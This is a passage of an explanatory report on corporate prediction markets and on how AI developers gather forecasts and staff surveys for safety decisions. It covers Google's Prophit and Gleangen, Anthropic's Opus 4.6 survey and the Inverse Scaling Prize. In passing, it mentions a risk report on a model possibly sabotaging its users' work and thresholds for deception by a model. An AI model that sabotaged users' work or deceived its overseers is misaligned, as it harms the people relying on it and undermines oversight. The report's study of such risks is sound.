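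Eight of the twelve forecasts could be compared with an official forecast, and the market was closer in six. For one product, the official forecast was 249, the market's was 230 and actual sales were 220. On average, the official forecasts missed by 22% and the market's by 18% to 20%, depending on how the average is calculated. This is weak evidence of an advantage. If the two methods were equally good, the market would still be closer in at least six of eight comparisons about 14% of the time, and six of the eight comparisons came from just two rounds of trading in 1997. Where the official forecast was furthest off, it was 60% too high and the market's was 56% too high.

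The market was more useful for showing which way an official forecast was likely to be wrong. In all eight cases, it put more than half of the probability on the correct side, though in one case the split was 54% to 46%. Managers could use such a warning without abandoning the official forecast.

Intel later tested a related system over a longer period. According to *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation*, the system's sales forecasts were very accurate, especially over short periods, and often beat Intel's internal forecast.

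### Google, Ford and Koch Industries

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied much larger markets at Google, Ford and a company they call Firm X. Their 2013 draft, the source of the detailed figures below, identifies Firm X as Koch Industries, which produces fuels, chemicals and other basic materials. Cowgill had helped create Google's market, and Zitzewitz had worked at Google and Ford.

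| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Who could trade | All staff | Staff in marketing, engineering and design | 58 chosen employees |
| Number who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades per person | 48 | 10 | 220 |
| Type of market | Order book | Market scoring rule | Market scoring rule |
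| Rewards | $10,000 in raffle prizes each quarter | A few $100 gift certificates | Public recognition |

**Google** asked employees to predict whether it would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching chat inside Gmail on time or reaching a certain number of users. It also asked about competitors, and roughly a third of all questions were just for fun. Trading on the fun and serious questions tended to rise and fall together, so the fun questions may have drawn people to the market.

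**Ford** had its staff trade on how many vehicles of each model it would sell in a given week, and on whether focus groups would like proposed features such as a built-in vacuum cleaner. Focus groups are small and expensive, so Ford combined the staff's forecasts with the groups' answers. In 2011, it announced that the trading had led it to reject the vacuum cleaner and a Ford-branded bike carrier.

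**Koch's** market covered events outside the company that affected its business, including elections, unemployment and the price of spandex in China. The manager who started the market also wanted to teach colleagues to think in probabilities.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the markets' forecasts with experts' forecasts by mean squared error, the measure behind the Brier score. Ford had a professional forecaster, whose numbers most traders could not see. Google and Koch had no formal forecasts for these questions, but they had asked experts to divide the possible results into equally likely ranges or to choose a threshold that the result had even odds of exceeding. Cowgill and Zitzewitz worked out the experts' forecasts from those choices and compared them with prices from the first day of trading.

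| Forecast | Market's mean squared error compared with the expert's |
|---|---|
| Ford's weekly sales | 26% lower |
| Demand for Google's products | 27% lower |
| Koch's economic questions with several ranges | 8% lower |
| Koch's economic questions with one threshold | 9% lower |

Squaring the errors makes the gains look larger, since a 26% cut in squared error is a cut of about 14% in the typical error. Ford's result was based on only 78 forecasts and was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). It is still impressive because Ford needed accurate sales forecasts to plan production, whereas Google's product managers may have put little effort into choosing their ranges.

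Ford's expert also had information that the market forecast didn't reflect. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that the combination of the two forecasts that best fitted actual sales had a weight of 0.67 on the market and 0.38 on the expert, so Ford could have made better forecasts by using both.

The study may overstate how well internal markets work in general, because companies with poor results were probably less likely to keep their markets running or share the data. *Corporate prediction markets work well, given time* (2015) raises this concern. The Google comparison covers only questions about demand. Google had no expert forecasts for questions about deadlines, where its traders made their largest errors.

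### Optimism and how it faded

Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, measured the optimism of Google's traders using questions with two possible answers, one of them better for the company. Contracts on the better answer traded at an average price of 46 cents but paid only about 20 cents on average.

Bad luck could produce the same pattern, but Google's stock more than tripled during the study, so a run of disappointments is an unlikely explanation. The bias was also strongest on whether projects would finish on time, which staff could influence, and did not appear on questions about outside events. Mood seems to have contributed to the bias. After the stock rose 2% in a day, traders overpriced good outcomes by about four more percentage points, and the effect faded after a day.

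New employees made more optimistic bets than others. Google advised staff to set goals that they would meet about 65% of the time, and people who had just left university may have mistaken the goals for forecasts. People working on a project, and their friends, also tended to bet on its success, perhaps because they were overconfident or trying to impress management. Together they made only about 10% of the trades, and experienced engineers at headquarters made money by betting the other way.

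In early 2005, traders overpriced good outcomes by about 21 percentage points compared with neutral ones, but this bias had disappeared by September 2007. Traders with good records bet against the bias and kept taking part, while less successful traders were more likely to leave. Ford's sales market improved similarly over 13 weeks because it settled questions every week, so traders quickly learned how they had done.

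Traders in Ford's market on new features gave features with mixed support among staff a reasonable chance of success, but focus groups almost never liked them enough. The market had no chance to improve, because after about two weeks Ford started paying traders according to the final market price instead of the focus groups' answers. A trader paid this way can profit by guessing what colleagues will think, even if they are all wrong, so the price is no longer tied to the real outcome.

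Koch's market had almost no bias from the beginning. Its traders were carefully chosen and very active, but the questions probably helped too, because they were about things like the unemployment rate, which nobody at Koch was responsible for.

### How opinions spread through an office

Cowgill and colleagues also used Google's records to study how information moved around the company. They knew where each trader sat, what projects each worked on and, from a survey, whom each turned to for advice.

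A trader was 12% to 20% more likely to bet on an outcome if a colleague ten feet away had already bet on it. People on different floors of the same building bet no more alike than people in different cities. Zitzewitz told The Dartmouth (2008), a student newspaper, "Only 100 feet away, it's like a different city." Working relationships also made people's bets more similar, but friendship had little effect.

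Sitting near each other seems to have made Google employees' bets more similar. Google's US staff moved desks about every 90 days, which helped Cowgill and colleagues test whether people who already thought alike had simply chosen to sit together. Employees still bet like the people they had sat near three months earlier, but did not yet bet like those they would sit near three months later.

Many questions had little to do with employees' main jobs, so employees may have discussed them only when it was convenient. Engineers across a whole company would probably discuss a major training run, so seating might matter less for forecasts about it.

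### The rise and end of Prophit

Google's market was called Prophit. Cowgill proposed it on an internal message board after reading James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds*, and several engineers helped him build it in the one day a week that Google let staff spend on their own ideas. It opened in April 2005, with prices on the home page of the company's internal website. According to Schwarz, about 20% of employees placed bets over the next three years.

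The best-known example of the influence of Google's internal market concerns a senior executive position that the company had planned to fill for six quarters in a row. Traders gave it very little chance of succeeding. At a company-wide meeting, another executive joked that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". He then said that management had looked into the problem, changed its plans for the new team and decided what kind of candidate it wanted. Google filled the job that quarter.

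Management seems to have acted because of the price, but Google might have made the hire anyway. Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to measure such effects by randomly choosing which goals would have a market, but they found that Google had too few suitable goals for such an experiment to detect any realistic effect.

Prophit's creators wanted to turn it into a public product. But US states had different gambling laws, so Google asked the CFTC, a federal regulator, to oversee such markets nationally. Yahoo and Microsoft joined the proposal, and two of Prophit's creators went to Washington in March 2010 to argue for it. By then, the financial crisis had turned opinion against loosening financial rules, and the proposal stalled.

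With no way to launch publicly, the team struggled to get engineers. It tried adding forecasts to a social network for Chinese users, which Google later cancelled. Most of the founders left, and the last markets paid out in mid-2011. In 2012, Cowgill wrote to the group that they should have treated the internal market as "a product in its own right".

Poor forecasts were therefore not the reason Prophit closed. But if managers had relied on those forecasts, someone would probably have paid to keep it running. Cowgill told Schwarz that the team had tried to make Prophit popular with employees instead of promoting its forecasts to decision-makers.

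### Why companies closed accurate markets

Google's experience was not unusual. Michael Story, who used to work for the Good Judgment Project, writes in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* that the few organisations that tried internal forecasting have mostly given it up. In 2021, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland reviewed the evidence for Upstart, a lending company that was considering a market. In *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, they advised against a company-wide market, though they were much more confident that markets had failed to catch on than they were about the reasons.

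One possible reason is that the forecasts **cost more than they were worth**. If 20 employees who earn $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a question, that question costs $1,000 to $40,000 in staff time. Yagudin and colleagues guess that Google's market used $1.5 million of working time, with a range of $50,000 to $15 million. Even $40,000 would be cheap for the forecast in the earlier safeguards example, which was worth $500,000. But many company forecasts change nothing. For example, a manager who learns that a project will be late may already be doing everything possible to speed it up.

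Another explanation is that managers prefer to be able to deny seeing a failure coming. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it predicted problems with a project. One of the projects became a well-known disaster. Cowgill and Zitzewitz don't name the companies, so outsiders cannot check these accounts, but cost alone does not easily explain the timing.

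The managers may have had better reasons than self-protection. They may already have known about the problems, in which case the market mainly spread discouraging news. A price can also give employees inside information that affects the company's shares. Google avoided questions about its advertising auction revenue for this reason. *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2007) warns that insider-trading rules may discourage companies from trying such markets.

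It is also possible that **accuracy was nobody's main goal**. Hanson argues in Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011) that managers can get more effort from a team that thinks a deadline is possible but uncertain. A market price of 5% or 95% would remove that uncertainty. Companies may also prefer managers who promise too much, because they push their teams harder when they fall behind. Schwarz encountered a less deliberate form of the problem when he offered forecasts from Gleangen, Google's second market, to the people planning Google's data centres. Most of the managers accepted that the forecasts would be more accurate, but their incentives were to make the process more transparent and easier to adjust.

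Hanson also explains why a useful tool might fail to spread. He argues in Overcoming Bias' *Fail Faster* that when few companies use markets, a manager who proposes one for a project implies that people are not telling the truth about it. If every project had a market, refusing one would look suspicious instead. In 2014, however, he told GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that it was unclear why most organisations were reluctant to use them.

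Sempere doubts explanations based on managers' self-interest. He argues that if markets were as useful as advertised, they would have spread after the early trials. Companies readily buy statistical software that predicts sales, which suggests to him that markets cost too much or help too little. Yagudin does not think companies are that good at adopting useful methods. Sales software also does not let a junior engineer bet that the boss's project will miss its deadline, so managers could welcome the software and still feel threatened by a market.

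Markets have had successes on those uncomfortable questions. Yagudin and colleagues cite a market at Siemens that predicted a software project would miss its deadline when the company's planning tools suggested it could finish on time. They also report that Microsoft's markets were good at predicting how long work would take and how outside reviewers would rate products. Hanson (2007), in *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint*, calls the schedule forecasts a big win but notes that interest in them was low.

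The evidence fits a mixture of these explanations. Cost alone can explain why a company would close a market whose forecasts changed few decisions, but discomfort better explains why managers restricted four markets after bad news. Koch's market was still running in 2013, after more than five years. A senior manager supported it, and colleagues had little reason to object to its questions, which were about the outside world. It also improved least on the experts' forecasts, perhaps because its traders had less private information about those subjects.

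### What should carry over to AI

Traders at AI developers will probably also be too optimistic about deadlines, because these companies also hire many new people and set ambitious goals. In a new market's first few months, a developer should be cautious about a high price on a training run finishing on time. It could also open such questions to experienced engineers from other teams, who can profit by trading against the project team's optimism.

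The direction of the bias is harder to predict in forecasts of a model's abilities. A high score on a hacking test is good news for people who want a stronger model but bad news for people who want to release it without delay. Crowds outside the companies have also tended to underestimate AI progress. A developer therefore shouldn't lower every forecast just because Google's traders were too optimistic. It should record errors separately for deadlines, test scores and capability thresholds.

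Traders at an AI developer should improve with practice only if they get enough results to learn from. Google settled about 25 to 30 questions each quarter, and its traders still took more than two years to lose their optimism. A developer with three major models a year could add weekly questions about smaller training runs and routine tests.

The markets' advantage over experts is less likely to carry over to AI developers. A car company can compare this week's sales with hundreds of earlier weeks, but a new model may have abilities that no earlier one had. When forecasting scores on established benchmarks, a market would also have to beat a fitted curve, which is harder than beating a product manager's rough ranges. Ford's experience with new features also suggests that staff can misjudge how outsiders will react to something new.

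Managers' dislike of bad news could be a bigger problem for an AI developer. If the market forecasts a high probability that the next model will cross a capability threshold, the developer might have to delay a launch worth far more than one of Ford's accessories. Before the market opens, the developer can name the person who will receive the forecast and write down what that person will do if the price passes a certain level. Managers would then find it harder to ignore the price or close the market when the news is bad.

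## What AI developers have tried

AI developers have set up internal markets, recruited outside forecasters and surveyed their own staff about what a model can do. They have published very little about how well any of this worked. The table shows what kind of evidence is public for each attempt.

| Attempt | Where the evidence comes from | Published accuracy figures |
|---|---|---|
| Google's second internal market, Gleangen (from 2020) | Google's own article, a research paper and the market's founder | Yes, for some questions |
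| Google's contest on language models (2022) | The founder | None |
| A market on safety measurements at Waymo (before 2020) | The founder | None |
| Anthropic's internal market (by 2024) | A conference announcement and a press report | None |
| Forecasts before GPT-4's release (by March 2023) | OpenAI's own report | None |
| Anthropic's staff surveys (2025 and 2026) | Anthropic's documents and an outside review | None |

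### Google's second market

In April 2020, a month after Google sent its staff home because of Covid-19, the engineer Dan Schwarz opened Gleangen, an internal prediction market, to all employees. Early questions covered when offices would reopen and when vaccines would be available. Schwarz recalls that prices pointed to a new pandemic policy long before it took effect several times. By late 2022, about 15,000 people, or 8% of the staff, had placed a bet, ten times as many as had used Prophit, Google's first market. More than 1,000 people traded each month.

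*Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021) describes how Google made its internal market, Gleangen, easy to use for people who had never traded. Users trade by filling in what looks like a poll. If the market shows a range of 40% to 50% for an event, an employee who thinks the event is more likely can click once to say "higher". She can also enter her own range, such as 55% to 65%, and state how confident she is. The software turns her range into buy and sell offers in an order book, uses her confidence to set the number of contracts, and matches her with someone who disagrees.

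Employees could write their own questions, and a team of moderators corrected the wording. Bets were in play money. People who forecast well could stake more on later questions, which gave them more influence over the price.

The best accuracy figures come from Pratt and colleagues, who needed a human baseline for their test of Google's PaLM 2 model. They recorded Gleangen's forecasts for 78 undecided events on August 1, 2022. The market's Brier score was 0.133. Judging by the separate scores they give for events that did and did not happen, 20 of the 78 happened. A forecaster who knew that proportion in advance and gave every event a 26% chance would have scored 0.191. The market's error was 30% lower, so its traders could tell likely events from unlikely ones. Their forecasts averaged 33%, seven points too high, but with so few events, that gap could be due to luck. The market scored 0.141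 on a second set of questions.

These results cover only Covid-19, finance, the technology industry and miscellaneous topics. Pratt and colleagues left out the other five of Gleangen's nine categories because they concerned Google itself, and a public language model could not have known the relevant facts. Employees should have the greatest advantage over outsiders on those questions, but they are also most likely to be biased about them. Schwarz writes that he found the same optimism in Gleangen that economists had found in Prophit, but he gives no numbers.

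Google's article includes a graph of the market's calibration on its first 200 probability questions. Schwarz and Taylor describe the market as "fairly accurate". The graph sorts the questions by price into ten groups averaging 20 questions each, too few to reveal small errors. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2021) identified a visible error in the graph but didn't establish whether the traders had been too confident or too cautious. Google wrote the article partly to sell its cloud services, which is another reason to prefer the figures in the research paper.

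Trading was also uneven. In the data that Pratt and colleagues used, a typical question had about 100 trades, but some had only two and one had more than 2,800. Order books work worst when there are few traders, so Gleangen's average score may be a poor guide to how well it did on its least popular questions. Schwarz and Taylor suggest adding software that always offers to trade, which would partly solve this problem.

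### Who used Gleangen's forecasts

Gleangen was accurate, but Google employees told Astral Codex Ten in December 2021 that they had seen no evidence that executives paid much attention to it when making decisions. Employees mostly used it to find out when they would have to return to the office, and a few consulted it about their careers.

Schwarz had tried to change this. Over 18 months, he wrote, forecast and settled more than a thousand questions about Google's main businesses, and he once spent a weekend hanging flyers in office bathrooms. He also ran trials for groups ranging from the home-device division to the quantum computing team. Most managers were supportive, but few would commit any resources. He now blames himself for not doing more to find out what each manager needed.

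Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, has given a different explanation, based on Prophit. The questions the company most wanted answered, such as whether a planned acquisition would go through, were too sensitive to ask traders, because anyone who saw the price would have become an insider under securities rules. This explains why the company left the biggest questions out of a market open to all staff, but not why managers ignored forecasts about ordinary projects, so Schwarz's explanation probably accounts for more of the problem.

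Google eventually funded Gleangen, which became Schwarz's full-time job in early 2022 and then part of the company's behavioural economics team. In August 2024, the team was still trying to make it useful to senior managers, according to Schwarz, who had left by then. In Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), he calls it Google's "current internal prediction market". Google has not said publicly whether any executive now relies on it.

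### The contest that asked about the wrong company

By early 2022, Schwarz was convinced that language models were the most important challenge Google faced. He met the leaders of the teams working on LaMDA, Google's main language model at the time, and they wrote questions about technical milestones and the use of language models in Google's products. Google paid for prizes to attract more forecasters.

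Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its success alarmed Google's top executives. According to Schwarz, most employees who had helped develop language models or had used LaMDA were much less surprised. Google already had a prediction market designed to collect what these employees knew.

But the contest had asked them about Google. One question was whether the company would add language models to Gmail by spring 2023. Schwarz thinks executives would rather have known whether Microsoft would add them to Outlook. Another question was about the number of parameters (a measure of a model's size) in the next LaMDA, though a forecast about the next GPT would have been more useful. Managers don't lose budget over forecasts about a competitor, and Schwarz concludes that companies should ask for such forecasts because they avoid almost all the problems of judging colleagues' work.

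This is one person's account, and he ran the market. He also left Google in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, so he was not there to see how executives reacted. The contest's results are not public, so nobody outside Google can check whether its forecasts were accurate. His idea that executives would have consulted Gleangen about competitors is a guess, as he acknowledges by calling it "conceivable".

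His replacement questions have problems too. OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4, so a question about it could not have been settled. Employees also know less about a competitor than about their own company, and those who recently worked for the competitor may be legally bound to keep quiet. A company that wants forecasts about competitors could instead pay superforecasters or use AI forecasters. It could also look at public markets, but Schwarz considers the ones on AI too poor to inform decisions, partly because many are about who will lead a popularity ranking that week.

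The lesson is sound for decisions about strategy but less useful for decisions about safeguards, which depend mainly on what the developer's own next model will be able to do. A developer making both kinds of decision also needs to ask questions about its own models, and will have to deal with the office politics that Schwarz would rather avoid.

### A safety forecast at Waymo

Schwarz had already run into those politics at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google. His team measured safety using real driving, simulations and statistical models. Other parts of the company defined the same measurements differently, and they could not always see each other's data. When he was developing a measure of how likely a given manoeuvre was to cause a collision, the engineers he asked disagreed widely about which projects would improve it most. Waymo needed an answer because it prioritised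 projects by how much it expected them to improve the measure.

Schwarz also had a past failure in mind. In 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page challenged the team to provide 1,000 driverless rides a week within a year. Five years later, it was providing about 50 to 200. Schwarz imagined that a company-wide market on the challenge might have warned executives early enough for them to ask what was wrong and change course.

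At Waymo, Schwarz built a prototype that forecast his team's safety measurements, recruited colleagues to make predictions, and showed the results to every senior manager who would meet him. One vice-president said the forecasts would help divisions share safety information, but counted this against them because his division was trying to restrict such information. Schwarz found no manager to support the project and returned to Google less than a year after joining Waymo.

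The prototype's accuracy is unknown, and Schwarz is the only source for the story. But the prototype is the closest public example of what an AI developer would want, because its forecasts were about safety and could have changed what engineers worked on. The vice-president's objection may have been reasonable. In 2017, Waymo had accused a former engineer of taking its trade secrets to Uber, and Schwarz says restrictions on data tightened after the lawsuit. AI developers guard their secrets at least as closely. A private poll whose results went only to the people setting priorities might have addressed the objection, though it would not have helped the divisions share information.

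### Anthropic's internal market

Anthropic has its own internal prediction market. Schwarz reports that Keri Warr, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, announced it in summer 2024 at Manifest, a conference run by Manifold, and said it had a "focus on decision-makers". Prophit's team had neglected decision-makers.

The next public sign came in December 2025, when Kubinec wrote in *Prediction markets*, an issue of the newsletter The Deep View, that Google and Anthropic had both built internal markets where employees bet play money on questions such as when a team would finish a project. Kubinec was summarising a report by The Information, which was probably based on an insider's description.

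No results from Anthropic's market appear to be public, so outsiders do not know how many people trade, how accurate the prices are or whether a price has ever changed a decision. The one example in the press is about project deadlines, the subject on which Google's traders were most optimistic, so it is not very encouraging for safety planning. Anthropic may also ask about its models' abilities, but nobody has said so publicly.

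A developer could publish the number of settled questions in each category, the market's average Brier score and the score of a simple base-rate forecast without revealing secrets. Comparing the two scores would show whether the market predicted better than the base rate. Google released similar figures in a paper by Pratt and colleagues, but only for events outside the company.

### The forecasters OpenAI asked about GPT-4

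Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it used forecasters to predict the effects of the release. It had already predicted some of the model's abilities by fitting curves to smaller models. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI says it was worried about "acceleration risk", the risk that a release could push competitors to race, lower their safety standards and develop powerful AI sooner.

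OpenAI recruited "expert forecasters", chosen for their records in forecasting competitions, and asked them how changing the timing of GPT-4's release, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter announcement than GPT-3's.

OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, and it did not wait another six. It may still have considered the forecasts. A forecast that a delay would reduce racing does not establish that the delay would be worthwhile, and OpenAI does not say how large an effect the forecasters expected. The company also said it had learned from recent launches that quiet publicity does little when people can easily try a new ability. It called its approach "still experimental".

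The report leaves out the number of forecasters, their probabilities and the signs of acceleration they considered. Even with those details, outsiders could not score the main forecasts, because nobody can observe what would have happened after a delay. OpenAI could have made part of the exercise testable by also asking about the plan it followed, such as how many competitors would release a comparable model within a year of GPT-4. If the forecasters had been far off on that, OpenAI would have had less reason to trust their view of a delay.

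### Forecasts in safety rules

Developers' safety rules rely mainly on testing models that already exist, but some decisions under those rules involve an unstated forecast. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, defines capability thresholds, called "Critical Capability Levels", for weapons, hacking, AI research and deception by the model.

According to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach any of these levels. But it could help with cyberattacks much more than earlier Gemini models, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards for the first hacking level. This makes sense only if Google thought a later model had a reasonable chance of reaching that level soon. The report gives no probability or date, so nobody can check whether Google acted too early or too late.

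Gemini's results on AI research show why a single test score can be a poor basis for judging how close a model is to a threshold. Its average performance was below that of human experts, but in two cases its best attempts beat the best solution an expert had written. A developer who looked only at the average would think the threshold was further away than one who looked at the best attempts.

Google could have supplemented its tests with an explicit forecast by asking staff for the chance that the next Gemini model would reach the first hacking level within six months, and recording their answers. Anthropic has said that it may need such predictions, but so far it has publicly described only simpler methods.

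### Anthropic's staff surveys

When tests stop being informative, a developer can survey the people who use the model every day. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report on testing and safety published with the model, lists an "internal model use survey" after tests of the model's ability to work independently. Those tests included writing fast low-level code, training a language model and building a compiler.

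The survey mattered much more by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had to judge whether the model could automate the work of its entry-level researchers, which would have called for stronger safeguards. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of the relevant tests that they could no longer show how close it was to automating that work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of Anthropic's risk report, found that the company's conclusion rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff members.

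The survey asked whether, within the next three months, Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level (L4) researcher, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic concluded that the model could not easily do those jobs, and therefore argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 or any weaker model automating research was very low. METR noted that one of the 16 participants had never directly answered that the chance was below 50%, and it expected Anthropic to correct the risk report to make this clear. At most 15 people, then, clearly gave such an answer.

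In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz was alarmed that Anthropic had released the model based on an employee survey, though he thought every other developer's system was worse. In the second part of the review, he agreed with the decision to release it but warned that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and might give the wrong answer for a more capable model. A better survey could fix several of the method's weaknesses.

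**The 50% line** discards most of the information in people's estimates. Suppose that eight people privately put the chance at 10% and the other eight at 45%. All 16 would answer "below 50%", and the result would look unanimous. But their average is 27.5%, which is above the 20% tipping point in the earlier safeguards example. The survey as METR describes it would record a 2% chance and a 49% chance as the same answer. Asking each person for a number would fix this with almost no extra effort.

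Sixteen people also provide less evidence than sixteen independent forecasters would. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, they provide about as much evidence as 3.4 independent forecasters, and adding a few well-informed outsiders would help more than adding another hundred colleagues.

The respondents might be biased in either direction. Anthropic's employees benefit when it releases a successful model, which gives them a reason to say it is not dangerous. But programmers in METR's first productivity trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. People who overrate a model's help like this would be too quick to say it could replace a researcher. These biases may partly cancel out, but Anthropic would need to test its respondents' judgement to find out.

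People can also interpret the wording differently. One person may think a "drop-in" replacement has to attend meetings and choose its own projects, while another may think it only has to code and run experiments. They may also disagree about which improvements are "modest". The question needs a written definition that everyone reads before answering, much as a forecasting question needs resolution criteria.

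A better version would look like a small prediction poll. Anthropic could select respondents from several teams, including some with no role in the launch, and ask each privately for a probability before they discuss the question. It could then let them exchange reasons and answer again, as in the Delphi method. If someone gave an unclear answer, the organiser would follow up and record both replies. An outside reviewer such as METR could receive all the answers without names.

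The three-month deadline also makes it possible to score the survey. In May, Anthropic could have given Opus 4.6, with its improved tools, a sample of an entry-level researcher's assignments and asked reviewers to judge the results without knowing who had done the work. If the model had clearly failed, the employees who gave low probabilities would have earned some trust for the next survey. If it had come close, Anthropic would have learned that its staff had underestimated the model. Such a trial takes time, but surveys produce a track record only if they are scored.

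Anthropic's conclusion may still have been right. Researchers who have spent weeks working with a model may notice failures that no benchmark measures, and a survey that an outside group can review is better than an executive's unrecorded impression. Anthropic also did more than survey its staff. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 links to a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work. But the survey became the main evidence just as the decision was getting harder.

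Developers have sometimes been able to make an easier argument about later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concludes that the model does not exceed the abilities of the company's strongest model. A developer can often establish this by comparing test results. But the comparison can't show how close the strongest model is to a threshold, so the developer will again need a harder test or a better way of asking people whenever a new model becomes the strongest.

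### Whether forecasts change decisions

These examples show that developers collect forecasts and opinions, but apart from Anthropic's survey, there is little public evidence that the answers affected a safety decision. In 2026, a former top-ranked trader on Manifold argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that forecasting as a whole has the same problem.

The essay addresses effective altruists, who try to spend money where it does the most good. The writer estimates that the movement's donors have put nearly $100 million into forecasting, mostly into websites, tournaments, tools and research. After that much spending, he expects to see decisions that turned out better because of a forecast, but he knows of no result comparable to the hens freed from cages or the families protected from malaria. He suspects that people keep funding forecasting because it is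 an enjoyable game that feels like work, and that they start with a tool and look for a problem it might solve.

He also points out that most funding for forecasting has gone to platforms. If forecasts were valuable, he argues, buyers would instead pay teams of forecasters to answer important questions, or subsidise markets on them.

An employee of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a British organisation that sells forecasting services, replied below the essay. He agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money and that most of it had gone to the wrong things. But he said the centre earned most of its income by helping organisations with decisions, and that these clients had included leading AI developers. When asked about the work for AI developers, he said he couldn't give specifics, but hinted that it was similar to testing models for dangerous behaviour.

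The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute similarly said that the institute had informed decisions about AI companies' "capability scaling policies", the rules that link a model's abilities to safeguards, and had worked closely with some of the companies. He too could not share most details. Another commenter understood that AI companies were paying the institute for forecasts to help them plan safety measures.

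If companies are paying for forecasts, that partly answers the criticism, because a business has less reason than a donor to buy something useless. But this is weak evidence, since a developer might buy forecasts to reassure regulators, or commission them and then do what it had already planned. The people making these claims also sell forecasting or raise money for it. They may be right, but outsiders have no independent evidence.

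Claims about developers' own skill have a similar problem. The AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes US defence contracts under which AI companies were to forecast the risks from their products. The contracts refer to the companies' "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this description dubious. Nothing in the published record justifies the word "advanced", though the record is not enough to settle the matter.

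Even a forecast that influences a decision can make it worse. The institute's chief executive admitted that he had been "underwhelmed" by how well typical specialists and superforecasters predicted AI progress, and said they often underestimated it. A company that relied on such forecasts when it wrote its safety rules might have prepared too late. He hopes to identify forecasters with better records on AI. He also thinks developers gain most from conditional forecasts, which ordinary prediction markets handle badly. One example is a forecast of how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk of cyberattacks.

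He did offer one publicly documented example. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted that models would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. The tournament also found that progress on those benchmarks explained little of the disagreement about AI's effects. According to him, this helped persuade Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to fund better benchmarks. The funder's announcement cites the tournament. The decision was a grant programme, not a safeguard at an AI company, but it is the kind of result sought in the essay.

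A forecaster at a charitable fund defended the practice on other grounds. Almost everyone he interviewed while assessing a grant thought the main benefit came from having to write clear questions, bring disagreements into the open and record judgements that colleagues could compare later, and that accurate numbers were a side effect. He doubted that any important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. If he is right, a developer could benefit from a staff poll that was no more accurate than a trend line, but the benefit would be hard to prove.

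A developer could provide better evidence by writing down its plan before it sees a forecast, recording any later change, and letting an outside reviewer check the records. If it makes enough similar decisions, it could also give the forecast to only some teams, chosen at random. A researcher in the same discussion said she was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, although not at an AI developer.

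## Contests that look for model failures and harder tests

Forecasts can only cover questions that someone has thought to ask. An AI developer's staff tend to test a model in the ways they expect people to use it. A lawyer, a chess player and a chemist would each try things that no engineer at the company would. A contest lets the developer pay such people only for what they find, and one good find can justify reviewing hundreds of useless entries.

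Outsiders can also show that a model is better than its developer thought. If a thousand specialists write the hardest questions they can and the next model answers half of them, the developer learns of abilities that its old tests could not have shown.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models usually improve at a task as developers make them larger and train them on more text. In 2022, researchers mostly from New York University and the research nonprofit FAR AI opened a contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest and its results.

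The organisers offered one grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. Each entrant submitted at least 300 questions with answers, an argument for why the failure mattered, and a graph of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored.

The organisers then tested the entries on models from Anthropic and DeepMind that entrants could not use. If someone tries 50 tasks on GPT-3 and submits the one with the steepest decline, that decline may well be a fluke, which is unlikely to recur in another company's models. A developer could test an unreleased model the same way, because entrants never need access to it.

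Paid workers also answered a sample of at least 50 questions from each winning task and agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time. Without this check, an entrant could have made better models score worse by swapping "true" and "false" in an easy quiz.

Reviewers considered how clear the decline was, how many kinds of model showed it, and how new and important the failure was. They also asked whether someone who rebuilt the task from its description would see the same decline.

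The contest drew 50 entries in its first round and 49 in its second, some of them revised after feedback. Eleven won third prizes, one more than planned. Nobody won a larger prize, mainly because no entry convincingly showed that the failure it identified would have serious consequences in real use. McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by the likely cause of the decline in performance.

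| Likely cause | Example of a winning task |
|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instructions | End a famous saying with a different word |
| The model copies human mistakes | Judge whether a simple logical argument is valid |
| The model does an easier task instead | Answer a question that contains the word "not" |
| The examples in the prompt are misleading | Judge whether a bet was sensible, after examples in which every sensible bet won |

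### When the trends reversed

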